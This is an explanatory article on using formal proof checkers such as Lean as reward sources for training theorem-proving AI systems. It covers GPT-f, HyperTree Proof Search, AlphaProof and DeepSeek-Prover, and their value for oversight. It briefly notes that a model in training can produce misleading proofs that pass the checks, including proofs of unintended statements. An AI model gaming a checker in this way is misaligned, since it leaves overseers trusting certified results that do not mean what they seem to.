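# Formal proof checkers as reward sources for reinforcement learning, and what they add to AI capability and AI oversight

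## What a proof checker certifies, and how its verdict becomes a reward

A proof assistant is software that lets people or programs write formal proofs and then checks them. Lean, released in 2013, is now the usual choice in AI research; others include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Metamath. Mathematicians adopted such software because checking a long proof by hand is slow and error-prone. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how an author finds a tiny error, rebuilds the theorem and then finds more errors, a cycle that Lean cuts short.

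Since 2020 AI researchers have also used proof assistants to train language models. They have a model write proofs, run the checker on them and train the model on the ones that pass. For AI safety, the two uses have opposing effects, because a checker lets people trust a machine's proof without following it but can also help train a more capable machine. The value of either use depends on what the checker certifies, which is narrower than the word "proof" suggests.

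### One theorem, written twice

A formal statement is a claim in the proof assistant's language, and a proof must establish it exactly as written. Here is a small one in Lean:

```lean
theorem and_commutative (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
```

P and Q stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". If P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The example and its name come from Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

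Lean treats the statement as a type, in the programmer's sense in which 7 has the type "natural number", and it treats a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is then a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first claim into a proof of the second. So proving the theorem means writing a function that takes a pair and returns it in the other order:

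```lean
theorem and_commutative (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here `h` is the assumed proof of P ∧ Q, `h.left` and `h.right` are its two halves, and `And.intro` makes a new pair. Everything after `:=` is the proof term, a single object that contains the whole argument. Checking it is mechanical because `h.right` has type Q and `h.left` has type P, so the pair has type Q ∧ P, which matches the statement. If the halves were in their original order, the pair would have type P ∧ Q and Lean would reject it.

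Few people write long proofs this way. They use tactics, commands that advance a proof by a step and build part of the underlying term:

```lean
theorem and_commutative (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact h.right
  case right => exact h.left
```

After `intro h`, Lean displays one hypothesis, P ∧ Q, and one goal, Q ∧ P. The command `apply And.intro` splits that goal into two, Q and P, and each `exact` line closes one of them with the matching half of `h`. When no goals remain, the tactics have built the same term as before. Other tactics do far more per line. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's Lean-trained prover AlphaProof, proves this theorem with one `intro` and a call to `simp`, Lean's general simplifier.

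Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, the small trusted part of the system that accepts or rejects a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions of Lean's logic. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) had to call the kernel after every tactic because tactics sometimes generated incorrect proofs.

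Proofs also depend on axioms, which are statements that a system's users accept without proof. A false axiom undermines everything that depends on it, so Lean records which axioms each proof uses so that people can audit them. The theorem above uses none. AlphaProof's final check allowed the three that mathematicians working in Lean commonly accept. The first makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal. But Lean's reference manual lists seven standard axioms in all, so a report that Lean accepted a proof is incomplete unless it also says which axioms the proof used.

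Most proofs also build on earlier theorems, which Lean users get from Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors.

When the kernel accepts `and_commutative`, it certifies only that this term proves this statement, given Lean's logic, the definition of "and" and no axioms. If the author had wanted the corresponding theorem about "or" but had typed ∧ instead of ∨, the kernel would have accepted the same proof and certified a theorem the author did not intend. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Acceptance shows that a particular formal statement follows in a particular environment, but leaves open whether the statement captures the intended problem or whether the result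 is new. Researchers use the term "statement fidelity" for whether a formal statement says what its author or reader intended. A reader would see the slip at once in a one-line theorem, but even a competent reader can miss one in a statement that rests on pages of definitions.

Lean's developers say that ordinary checks protect against an honest author's mistakes, and they recommend further steps when a proof's author may be trying to mislead. A model in training can produce misleading proofs without intending to, because training reinforces whatever passes the checks.

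### Slow to find, quick to check

AlphaProof needed two to three days of computation for each of the three problems it solved from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. People can take far longer on large projects, such as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, which took more than 20 person-years according to Lample and colleagues.

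A computer can recheck all of Mathlib, which hundreds of people took years to write, in about a minute. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times independent checkers on the whole library, a file of 5.9 gigabytes. The fastest finishes in 63 seconds, and three more take less than a minute and a half. The file holds finished proof terms, so these times don't include running the tactics that built them. A single term can still be slow to check if it contains a long calculation.

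Because of this gap, a person can judge an AI's work without being as capable as the AI. Someone who could never have found AlphaProof's olympiad proofs can check them by running the kernel, and then needs to understand only the statements, whereas an ordinary referee also has to follow the argument.

Quick checking helps with training because a learning system makes many attempts, most of them bad, and each one has to be marked. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, gave quick checking as one of their main reasons for training language models on proofs. They compared theorem proving to the board game Go, where a program can also determine the winner without human judgment, and where self-play had already produced players stronger than any human.

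### What a reward is, and what each kind costs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system starts in some state, takes an action that leads to a new state, and at some point receives a number called the reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) explains that in a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. In a prover that works tactic by tactic, the state is the set of open goals with their hypotheses, and the action is a tactic.

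The simplest reward from a proof checker is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, so a nearly correct proof earns the same as gibberish. The reward also comes late, perhaps after dozens of steps, and a system that never completes a proof gets only zeros, which give it nothing to learn from. This is why the provers described below all start from a model that has already learned from existing proofs.

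Proof checkers are one of several sources of reward. When a problem has a known final answer, a program can compare the system's answer with it. For code, programmers write unit tests, which run a piece of a program and compare its output with the correct output. Answer comparison, unit tests and proof checkers all give verifiable rewards, meaning that a mechanical check computes them. People can also rate a system's output directly, or a developer can train a second model to predict their ratings and use its predictions as rewards.

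| Source of reward | What it costs | What it can get wrong | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computing time, plus the work of writing each formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of a statement nobody meant | Formalised mathematics; programs with a specification (a formal statement of what they must do) |
| Known final answer | Collecting problems with answers; comparing is almost free | Rewards a lucky guess or a right answer from bad reasoning | Problems with a short, definite answer |
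| Unit tests | Writing the tests and running the code | Passes a program that fails on untested inputs | Code that runs |
| Human ratings | A person's time for every output | Raters overlook errors or prefer what sounds good | Anything a person can judge |
| Learned judge | Human ratings to train it, then computing time | Makes its own mistakes, which training can learn to exploit | Roughly what human raters cover |

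The more kinds of task a reward source covers, the less reliable it is. A person can rate an essay or a piece of medical advice, but Lean can't check either until somebody turns the question into a formal statement. Asperti and colleagues point out that human feedback is too expensive to collect at the scale training needs, which is why developers train models to judge in place of people. Hubert and colleagues object that checking only the final answer doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound, and doesn't help on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

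Checking a proof takes very little compute, but producing formal statements to prove takes work, and a short supply of them limited the first systems trained on the checker's verdicts.

### Expert iteration, 2020 to 2022

Those systems used expert iteration. In each round, a model attempts proofs and then trains on the ones the checker accepts.

Polu and Sutskever built GPT-f at OpenAI in 2020 to prove theorems in Metamath, which has a single rule of proof, substitution, and a checker that fits into a few hundred lines of code. The model first learned from the main Metamath library, about three million proof steps from some 38,000 theorems. To prove something new, it took the open goal it had reached with the most confidence, proposed 32 candidate steps, kept the valid ones and queued the resulting subgoals. It repeated this up to 128 times per search. Polu and Sutskever then ran the prover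 over the training theorems, added the proofs it found to the training data, and labelled every goal the searches had visited as proved or unproved. The model learned from these labels to estimate whether a goal was provable, and the next round of searches used those estimates to choose which goals to work on.

The labels helped more than the new proofs. After two rounds, the model with about 700 million parameters proved 47.2% of a validation set, up from 42.6%, whereas retraining on its verified proofs alone brought it only to 43.2%. Increasing the attempts per theorem from 2 to 32, with a larger search, helped more than either, raising the score from 42.9% to 56.5%. On a held-out test set, the final system proved 56.2% of the theorems, against 21.2% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community also accepted 23 of its proofs into the library because they were shorter than the existing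 ones. Polu and Sutskever knew of no earlier case of a deep learning system contributing to a formal library.

Go had one advantage that theorem proving lacks. A program that plays against itself always meets an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as it improves. A prover faces a fixed list of statements, and if the hard ones are out of reach it learns nothing from them. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, tried to replace the opponent with a curriculum, a collection of statements of varied difficulty with no proofs attached. They moved GPT-f to Lean and ran this loop:

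1. The current model makes one proof search for each statement (eight for the contest-style problems).
2. The searches that end in a proof Lean accepts go forward; the rest drop out.
3. The researchers extract the proof steps, remove duplicates and merge them with those from earlier rounds and from Mathlib. Goals that a successful search visited but left unproved serve as negative examples.
4. They retrain the original base model on the merged data, and the result becomes the current model.

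After eight passes, more than 90% of the training data was the model's own work.

The clearest evidence that the model learned from the loop came from 5,600 machine-generated inequalities, graded by difficulty. The retrained model eventually proved 6 of the 800 at the hardest level. The same model without retraining proved none of them, although it also searched over repeated rounds.

The effect was modest on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems mostly at school level. When allowed 64 attempts at each problem (written pass@64), the model solved 33.6% of the 244 test problems before the rounds and 36.6% after them, a gain of about seven problems. To achieve this, the researchers wrote 327 practice problems in Lean by hand, of which the loop solved 100, and the full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100 graphics processor. They reported that the models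 still could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues developed at Meta, changed both the search and the loop. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, and the proof fails unless every one of them succeeds. The system therefore scored a goal by multiplying the estimated chances of its subgoals, so that two subgoals at 0.5 each gave 0.25:

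$$v(g) = \prod_{c \,\in\, \text{subgoals of } g} v(c)$$

The search chose where to go next using these scores, the policy's own preferences, and a count of what it had already tried. Training ran continuously, with some machines searching for proofs while others trained the model on the results. The search machines kept fetching the newest version of the model instead of waiting for a round to end.

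It reached 41.0% on the miniF2F test problems at 64 attempts. Hubert and colleagues list the 36.6% and the 41.0% together as part of the state of the art before AlphaProof. This comparison slightly overstates what the new method added, because the 41.0% model had practised on the statements, though not the proofs, of miniF2F's validation problems, which closely resemble the test problems. When Lample and colleagues instead used the 327-problem curriculum of Polu, Han and colleagues, they got 40.6%, with somewhat less computing than the earlier run. Their model scored 35.3% without any online training, so learning from verified searches added about five points.

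Lample and colleagues tested whether those gains came only from more attempts by giving a frozen model in Metamath as many attempts as one that kept learning. The frozen model stalled at 66% of the validation theorems, while the learning one had passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. They also found that a valid proof can be poor training material. On a set of mathematical identities, training on the shortest proofs of every goal the search had solved gave a success rate of 78.1%, compared with 40.6% for training on all the proofs. A checker accepts any valid proof, however roundabout, so the researchers had to add the preference for short proofs themselves.

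The developers of these systems said they wanted stronger reasoning, and Polu and Sutskever expected an advance in theorem proving to be an advance in reasoning more broadly. Other work on proof checkers aims to improve oversight, which is people's ability to tell whether an AI system's work is correct and acceptable. Developers can use the tools from that work in the same training loops. Any resulting gain in what AI systems can do would be a capability spillover, meaning a gain that results from work done for another purpose. The work could still be a differential advance, meaning that it improves oversight by more than it improves the capability that needs overseeing, compared with what would have happened anyway.

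How much does verification work intended to improve oversight also advance AI capabilities? Does it improve oversight enough to be a differential advance?

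## AlphaProof: tree search trained on Lean's verdicts

The provers of 2022 had too few statements to train on and too little computing time. Google DeepMind had the computing time and used some of it to generate more statements for training AlphaProof, which attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hubert and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. They treated a proof as a one-player game and modelled the system on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

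### The score

As in earlier provers, the state is the set of open goals and each move is a tactic. An attempt ends when the system completes a proof or uses up its computing budget.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies. The return, which is the sum of rewards from a state to the end of the proof, is therefore minus the number of tactics still needed, so shorter proofs score higher. This removes the need for the separate preference for short proofs that Lample and colleagues used.

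Some tactics split a goal into subgoals that all need proofs. The natural return for a split would be the sum over the subgoals. Hubert and colleagues use the minimum instead:

$$G(s) = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{subgoals of } s} G(c)$$

Suppose one tactic splits a goal into subgoals that need 3 and 7 tactics, and another splits it into two that need 5 each. The sum is −10 for both splits, but the minimum is −7 for the first and −5 for the second, so the system learns to prefer the even split.

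An even split makes sense because search difficulty grows much faster than proof length. If a search had to try every sequence of moves, with six options at each step, a seven-step proof could take about 280,000 sequences, while two five-step proofs could take about 15,600 in total.

To work on one subgoal at a time, AlphaProof's custom search software temporarily closes the others with a placeholder axiom that proves anything. A placeholder left in a finished proof would make it worthless, so AlphaProof checks every proof separately at the end. It runs the standard Lean program on a file containing the original statement and the proof, and a further command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three commonly accepted axioms. A bug in the search software could waste computing time, but it should not cause this check to accept a false proof.

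The team also wrote, for its own use, about 100 elementary theorems and several general tactics that Mathlib lacked. Many of these are now in Mathlib, where anyone can use them.

### How the search chooses a tactic

The network has 3 billion parameters and produces two outputs for each state. Its policy proposes tactics, and its value estimates the return, which amounts to guessing how many tactics remain. A tree search uses both. Each pass of the search starts at the original statement and walks down through states it has already explored. At each state *s*, it picks the tactic *a* with the highest score:

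$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q(s,a) measures how good the tactic looks so far, and N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried it. The second term shrinks with each try, so the search mostly follows tactics that look good but sometimes returns to ones it has tried less often.

Q converts the estimated number of remaining tactics into a number between 0 and 1:

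$$Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

Here V(s,a) is minus the estimated number of tactics left, and the paper's supplement sets the discount γ to 0.99. A tactic that should finish the proof at once gets Q = 1. Q is 0.94 if seven tactics remain and 0.61 if fifty remain.

The other settings in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues give the policy less influence on this choice than the formula suggests. With τ set to 200, the exponent 1/τ makes the weights of different tactics nearly equal. A tactic with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.997, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.977. The policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree. The factor c(s) starts near 0.001 and grows as the search revisits a state, so the search follows the value estimates closely at first and explores more widely as it continues.

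When a pass reaches an unexplored state, the network proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. The search discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and passes the network's estimate for the new state back up the tree. After about 2,150 visits to a state, the network begins proposing more tactics for it.

At a split, the search reverses its usual preference by replacing Q with 1 − Q, so it works first on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. A split is useless if any subgoal fails, so finding a hopeless one early saves work. The search passes the minimum of the subgoals' values back up the tree, to match the return. HyperTree Proof Search multiplied the subgoals' chances of success, so a split into many easy subgoals could score badly. Under AlphaProof's rule, extra easy subgoals don't lower the split's value.

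### Eighty million statements

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs new statements to practise on. Polu, Han and colleagues had written 327 by hand. Hubert and colleagues instead used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements or proofs. They turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many were alternative translations of the same text, and the team retranslated old problems as the translator improved.

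The translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model at the time. Experts wrote about 2,500 Lean statements and, for about 50 of them, the reasoning behind the translation. Using those 50 as examples, Gemini generated reasoning for the rest, which yielded about 7,000 training examples. Gemini then translated problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the trusted one. The translations that passed joined the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

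This equivalence test would pass a translation that changed the problem if the prover could prove both versions outright. Lean treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and any two provable statements imply each other, whatever they are about. Keeping the prover weak reduces this risk on hard problems but not on easy ones.

A panel of about three Lean experts judged the finished translator on 50 IMO problems. The translator got 60% right at the first attempt. Its accuracy was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics (counting and arrangement). On 50 problems from the Putnam contest for undergraduates, it got 64% right. Each attempt included some filtering, such as a majority vote among candidates and quick attempts to prove or disprove them. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the 80 million training statements, which probably came from easier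 problems on average.

An autoformalisation accuracy of 60% was enough for training, since even an unfaithful translation gives the prover a definite claim to prove or disprove. It would not be enough for oversight, because someone who relied on this translator to check an IMO-level claim would get a proof of the wrong statement about two times in five.

### Learning from proofs and disproofs

Before the network attempted any of these statements, it learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. In the main training that followed, it learned from its own proofs.

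A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker assigns the statements. It decides at random, with equal odds, whether the system should try to prove a statement or disprove it by proving its negation. Disproof is useful because mistranslated statements are often false, and a system that only tried to prove statements would gain nothing from the false ones. Lean can check a disproof like any other proof, so it also becomes training data.

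The matchmaker favours statements at the edge of what the system can do:

| Record of the statement | Weight in selection |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or sometimes solved and sometimes not | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

An attempt starts with a budget of 250 search passes. The budget rises by 17% for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000 passes. This partly fills the role of an evenly matched opponent in Go, because the typical statement gets harder as the system improves.

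The system discards failed attempts and trains the network on proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, with 10% of each training batch coming from Mathlib. The policy learns to predict the tactic that the proof used in each state, and the value function learns to predict how many tactics remained. The score of −1 per tactic guides the search towards short proofs, but it never penalises a failure directly because failed attempts are left out of training.

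This is close to expert iteration, with a more elaborate search and no pauses between rounds. Stanislas Polu, who had built GPT-f with Sutskever, had tried hard to get gains from this kind of tree search, and he guessed that simple expert iteration would have worked as well. A participant quoted his bet on the Lean community's forum when Wieser (2024) announced AlphaProof there in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. The AlphaProof paper's text and methods describe no run without the tree search, so they don't show whether Polu was right.

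AlphaProof required a lot of computation, which Hubert and colleagues measure in TPU-days. A TPU is Google's chip for neural networks, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day. Translating the problems into statements to prove took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than learning to prove them. The main training took about 80,000, the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days, and imitating Mathlib's proofs took only about 10. Hubert and colleagues think that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

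### Training on one problem

The trained system cannot solve some problems even after a long search, and further attempts yield no proofs to learn from. For these problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it resumes training on variants of the problem it has been given.

Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by a collection of 791 examples. A variant may simplify the problem, generalise it, state a lemma that might help or explore an analogy. A program generates others by systematically altering the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants seed new ones for up to 15 rounds, until the problem has hundreds of thousands. Lean only has to check that each variant is well formed, since a false one can still be disproved.

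A copy of the trained network then goes through the same loop, with the original problem and its variants in place of the 80 million statements. It solves the easier variants first and learns from those proofs, which helps it prove harder variants and sometimes the original problem, and it stops once the original is proved.

Known final answers could not supply the reward here, because nobody has worked out the solutions to several hundred thousand newly invented variants.

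### What the computing bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three benchmarks. The first was a version of miniF2F whose faulty statements they had corrected. The second, formal-imo, contains 258 past IMO problems formalised by experts. It excludes geometry because Mathlib lacked much of what was needed to state such problems. The third, PutnamBench-test, contains 189 Putnam problems that the team kept out of training.

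| Computing per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even the two-minute search beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had the best earlier scores that Hubert and colleagues list, 88.9% on miniF2F and 5.3% on PutnamBench-test. The miniF2F comparison is approximate because other teams used uncorrected versions of the benchmark.

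The main training improved the network as well as the search results. By the end, the system solved about 30% of the historical IMO problems with 300 search passes, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more searching.

The benefit of test-time training is harder to measure. Test-time training added about 15 percentage points on both formal-imo and PutnamBench-test compared with a 12-hour search, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. The paper reports no ordinary search that used 500 TPU-days, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of more computing. Lample and colleagues had made a cleaner comparison by giving a frozen model as many attempts as one that kept learning.

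The formal-imo test used about 129,000 TPU-days (500 for each of 258 problems), more than all of the main training.

Combinatorics stayed weak throughout. The Hubert and colleagues supplement breaks the formal-imo results down by subject:

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
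| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The translator also did poorly in combinatorics, getting only a third of its test problems right. Poor translations may have left the prover with less useful practice in that subject, although the paper doesn't test that explanation. People also find these problems hard to formalise, as one of the Lean experts who worked on the project said in the discussion Wieser started.

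The benchmarks are imperfect tests of reasoning because the network may have seen solutions to old contest problems in training. Hubert and colleagues kept all Lean code out of its early training and removed from the main training set any problems that resembled the test problems. But they acknowledge that the web text used in early training may have included solutions written in ordinary language. A new contest avoids this problem.

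### The 2024 Olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. The judges had advised that solving the formal problems mattered, not translating them. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts' attempts failed on the first day.

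Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example to find all pairs of whole numbers with some property. Lean can only check a definite claim, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to disprove each candidate, searching for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

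Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, confirmed that the system received its problem statements with the answer left blank. Readers of the published proofs could think the team supplied the answers, because the Lean statement for problem 2, for example, already contains the solution, the single pair (1, 1).

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

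The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged all four solutions and gave them full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Hubert and colleagues knew of no earlier AI system that had reached medal level.

The score is comparable to a student's, but it was achieved under different conditions. Contestants have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and read the problems in ordinary language. In the discussion that Wieser started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard questioned whether a system could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a single problem, since the students would also have solved more with that much time. Gowers, quoted in Scientific American, still thought the result was well beyond earlier automatic provers and expected the times to fall.

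The proofs were correct but very hard to read. Floris van Doorn, another participant in the forum discussion, worked through the opening of the proof of problem 2, which is an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The first case contains all the substantive reasoning, and the second is dismissed as trivial. He also couldn't work out the purpose of some individual steps. Lean experts at DeepMind had added comments to the published versions to help readers. The scoring rule may have contributed to the problem, because it deducts one point per tactic, whether the tactic is a single word or several tangled lines.

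Kim Morrison, who also took part, wondered whether AI and human mathematicians would continue to understand each other. But she also thought a researcher who suspects that a small lemma is true could ask such a system to prove it, and that a checked proof would be valuable even if nobody understood it.

Relying on unread proofs requires keeping track of software versions. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader reported that one of the printed proofs no longer ran, and another participant explained that a tactic it used had since changed. Rechecking the proof requires the version of Lean and Mathlib from that time, which the paper identifies. Another reader asked why a chart in the paper marks problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints its proof. Nobody had answered by the end of February 2026. The chart may describe a different version of the system, since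 the contest used the one from July 2024.

### No test outside Lean

AlphaProof is strong evidence that a proof checker can help produce a more capable AI system. It also relied on tools for checking mathematics that other people had built, and Google DeepMind wrote that the system would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. But the capability it demonstrated was finding Lean proofs of contest problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that these problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics also needs new ones.

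How much this matters for AI in general depends on whether the training improved anything besides Lean proofs. The paper's main text, methods and supplement report no test of the trained network on reasoning outside Lean. A useful experiment would test the network on ordinary-language problems or programming before and after the 80,000 TPU-days of main training. This would take some extra work, because by then the network has specialised in reading Lean states and writing tactics. DeepMind tried a natural-language system on the same olympiad problems in 2024, but it was built separately on Gemini, so its results don't show what AlphaProof's network had learned.

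A developer could also have transferred the skill to a general-purpose model by training that model on the proofs. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that Google would do this with Gemini, but neither the announcement nor the paper reports that Google did.

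## DeepSeek-Prover: language models rewarded for whole proofs

AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic, and its search uses each response to choose what to try next. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its provers to write a complete proof at once, which Lean then accepts or rejects as a whole. This takes much less communication with Lean, but the model has to write each tactic without seeing which goals the earlier ones left open. If it gets those goals wrong early on, the rest of the proof is probably useless. A single verdict also carries less information than a response to each tactic, because it doesn't show how much of a failed proof was correct before the mistake.

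DeepSeek published three versions of DeepSeek-Prover between May 2024 and April 2025. V1 used Lean's proof checks to select training data, and V1.5 also used them as a reward during reinforcement learning. V2 kept that reward and added a general-purpose model that breaks hard theorems into lemmas.

### V1: Lean selects the training data

Few mathematicians write formal proofs, so a model has little to learn from. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, therefore generated their own.

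The DeepSeek-Prover researchers collected 869,659 problems from the web, mostly school and undergraduate exercises in algebra and number theory. A model with 7 billion parameters translated these into Lean. Many of the translations were too easy, so the same model graded them on a five-level scale, and the researchers dropped those with the two lowest grades.

Other translations had contradictory hypotheses. One assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of such a statement even though the proof is worthless. The model therefore tried to prove "False" from each statement's hypotheses. The researchers discarded the statements for which Lean accepted this proof, which left 712,073.

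Repairing a bad translation is harder than finding one. One problem is to prove that the square of a matrix's determinant is 154, where three of the matrix's entries are unspecified non-zero numbers a, b and c. The filter caught the contradictory hypothesis in the first translation, but the corrected version that Xin, Guo and colleagues print is also false. When a, b and c all equal 1, the determinant is 13, so its square is 169.

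At least 20% of the statements were still wrong after filtering, so the prover searched for a proof and a disproof of each one in parallel and stopped when Lean accepted either. The proofs and disproofs became training data, and the improved model began the next round by translating the problems again. This process, expert iteration applied to the statements as well as the proofs, produced about 8 million proofs.

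The share of miniF2F test problems that the model solved within 128 attempts rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over four further rounds. With 65,536 attempts, the final model reached 50.0%, compared with 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search. Training on proofs from Mathlib alone gave 31.2% at 128 attempts, while training on the generated proofs gave 42.6%. But the generated set was 13 times larger, so the higher score may be due to the amount of data alone.

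A fairer comparison used equal amounts of data. The model scored 42.6% when trained on proofs of statements with high grades and 38.1% when trained on proofs of statements with low grades, although Lean had accepted both sets of proofs.

### V1.5: Lean's verdict becomes a reward

Expert iteration discards failed proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) added a stage of reinforcement learning that uses them too. The model writes several proofs of the same theorem, Lean gives each a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and training makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

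The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced earlier that year in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If the proofs in a group have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of proof i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose Lean accepts 4 proofs out of 32. The mean reward is 4/32 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. An accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, about +2.65, and a rejected one gets −0.125/0.33, about −0.38. Each success therefore counts seven times as much as each failure. The advantages change with the number of successes:

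| Proofs accepted out of 32 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

If the proofs in a group all fail or all pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also zero, so developers have to avoid dividing by it. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves such groups out.

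Every token in a proof gets the advantage of the whole proof. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the proof. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ helps only until it reaches 1 + ε. If it is negative, lowering ρ helps only until it reaches 1 − ε. These limits stop a single batch from changing the model too much. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

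PPO, an older algorithm, compares each proof's reward with a prediction from a second network, which is trained alongside the model and is typically about as large. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction, which saves the memory and computing that the second network would need.

GRPO works best on theorems of medium difficulty. Xin, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs of each theorem. The absolute values of the 32 advantages add up to 32 when half the proofs pass, 21 when four pass and 11 when only one does. The team therefore kept about 4,500 theorems that the model could already prove on some attempts but not others.

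They also tested the model before and after this stage. The results below are for the mode in which it explains its reasoning in comments between tactics. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems.

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F-test | 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| miniF2F-test | 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| miniF2F-test | 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% |
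| miniF2F-test | 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| ProofNet-test | 128 | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| ProofNet-test | 3,200 | 21.0% | 22.0% |
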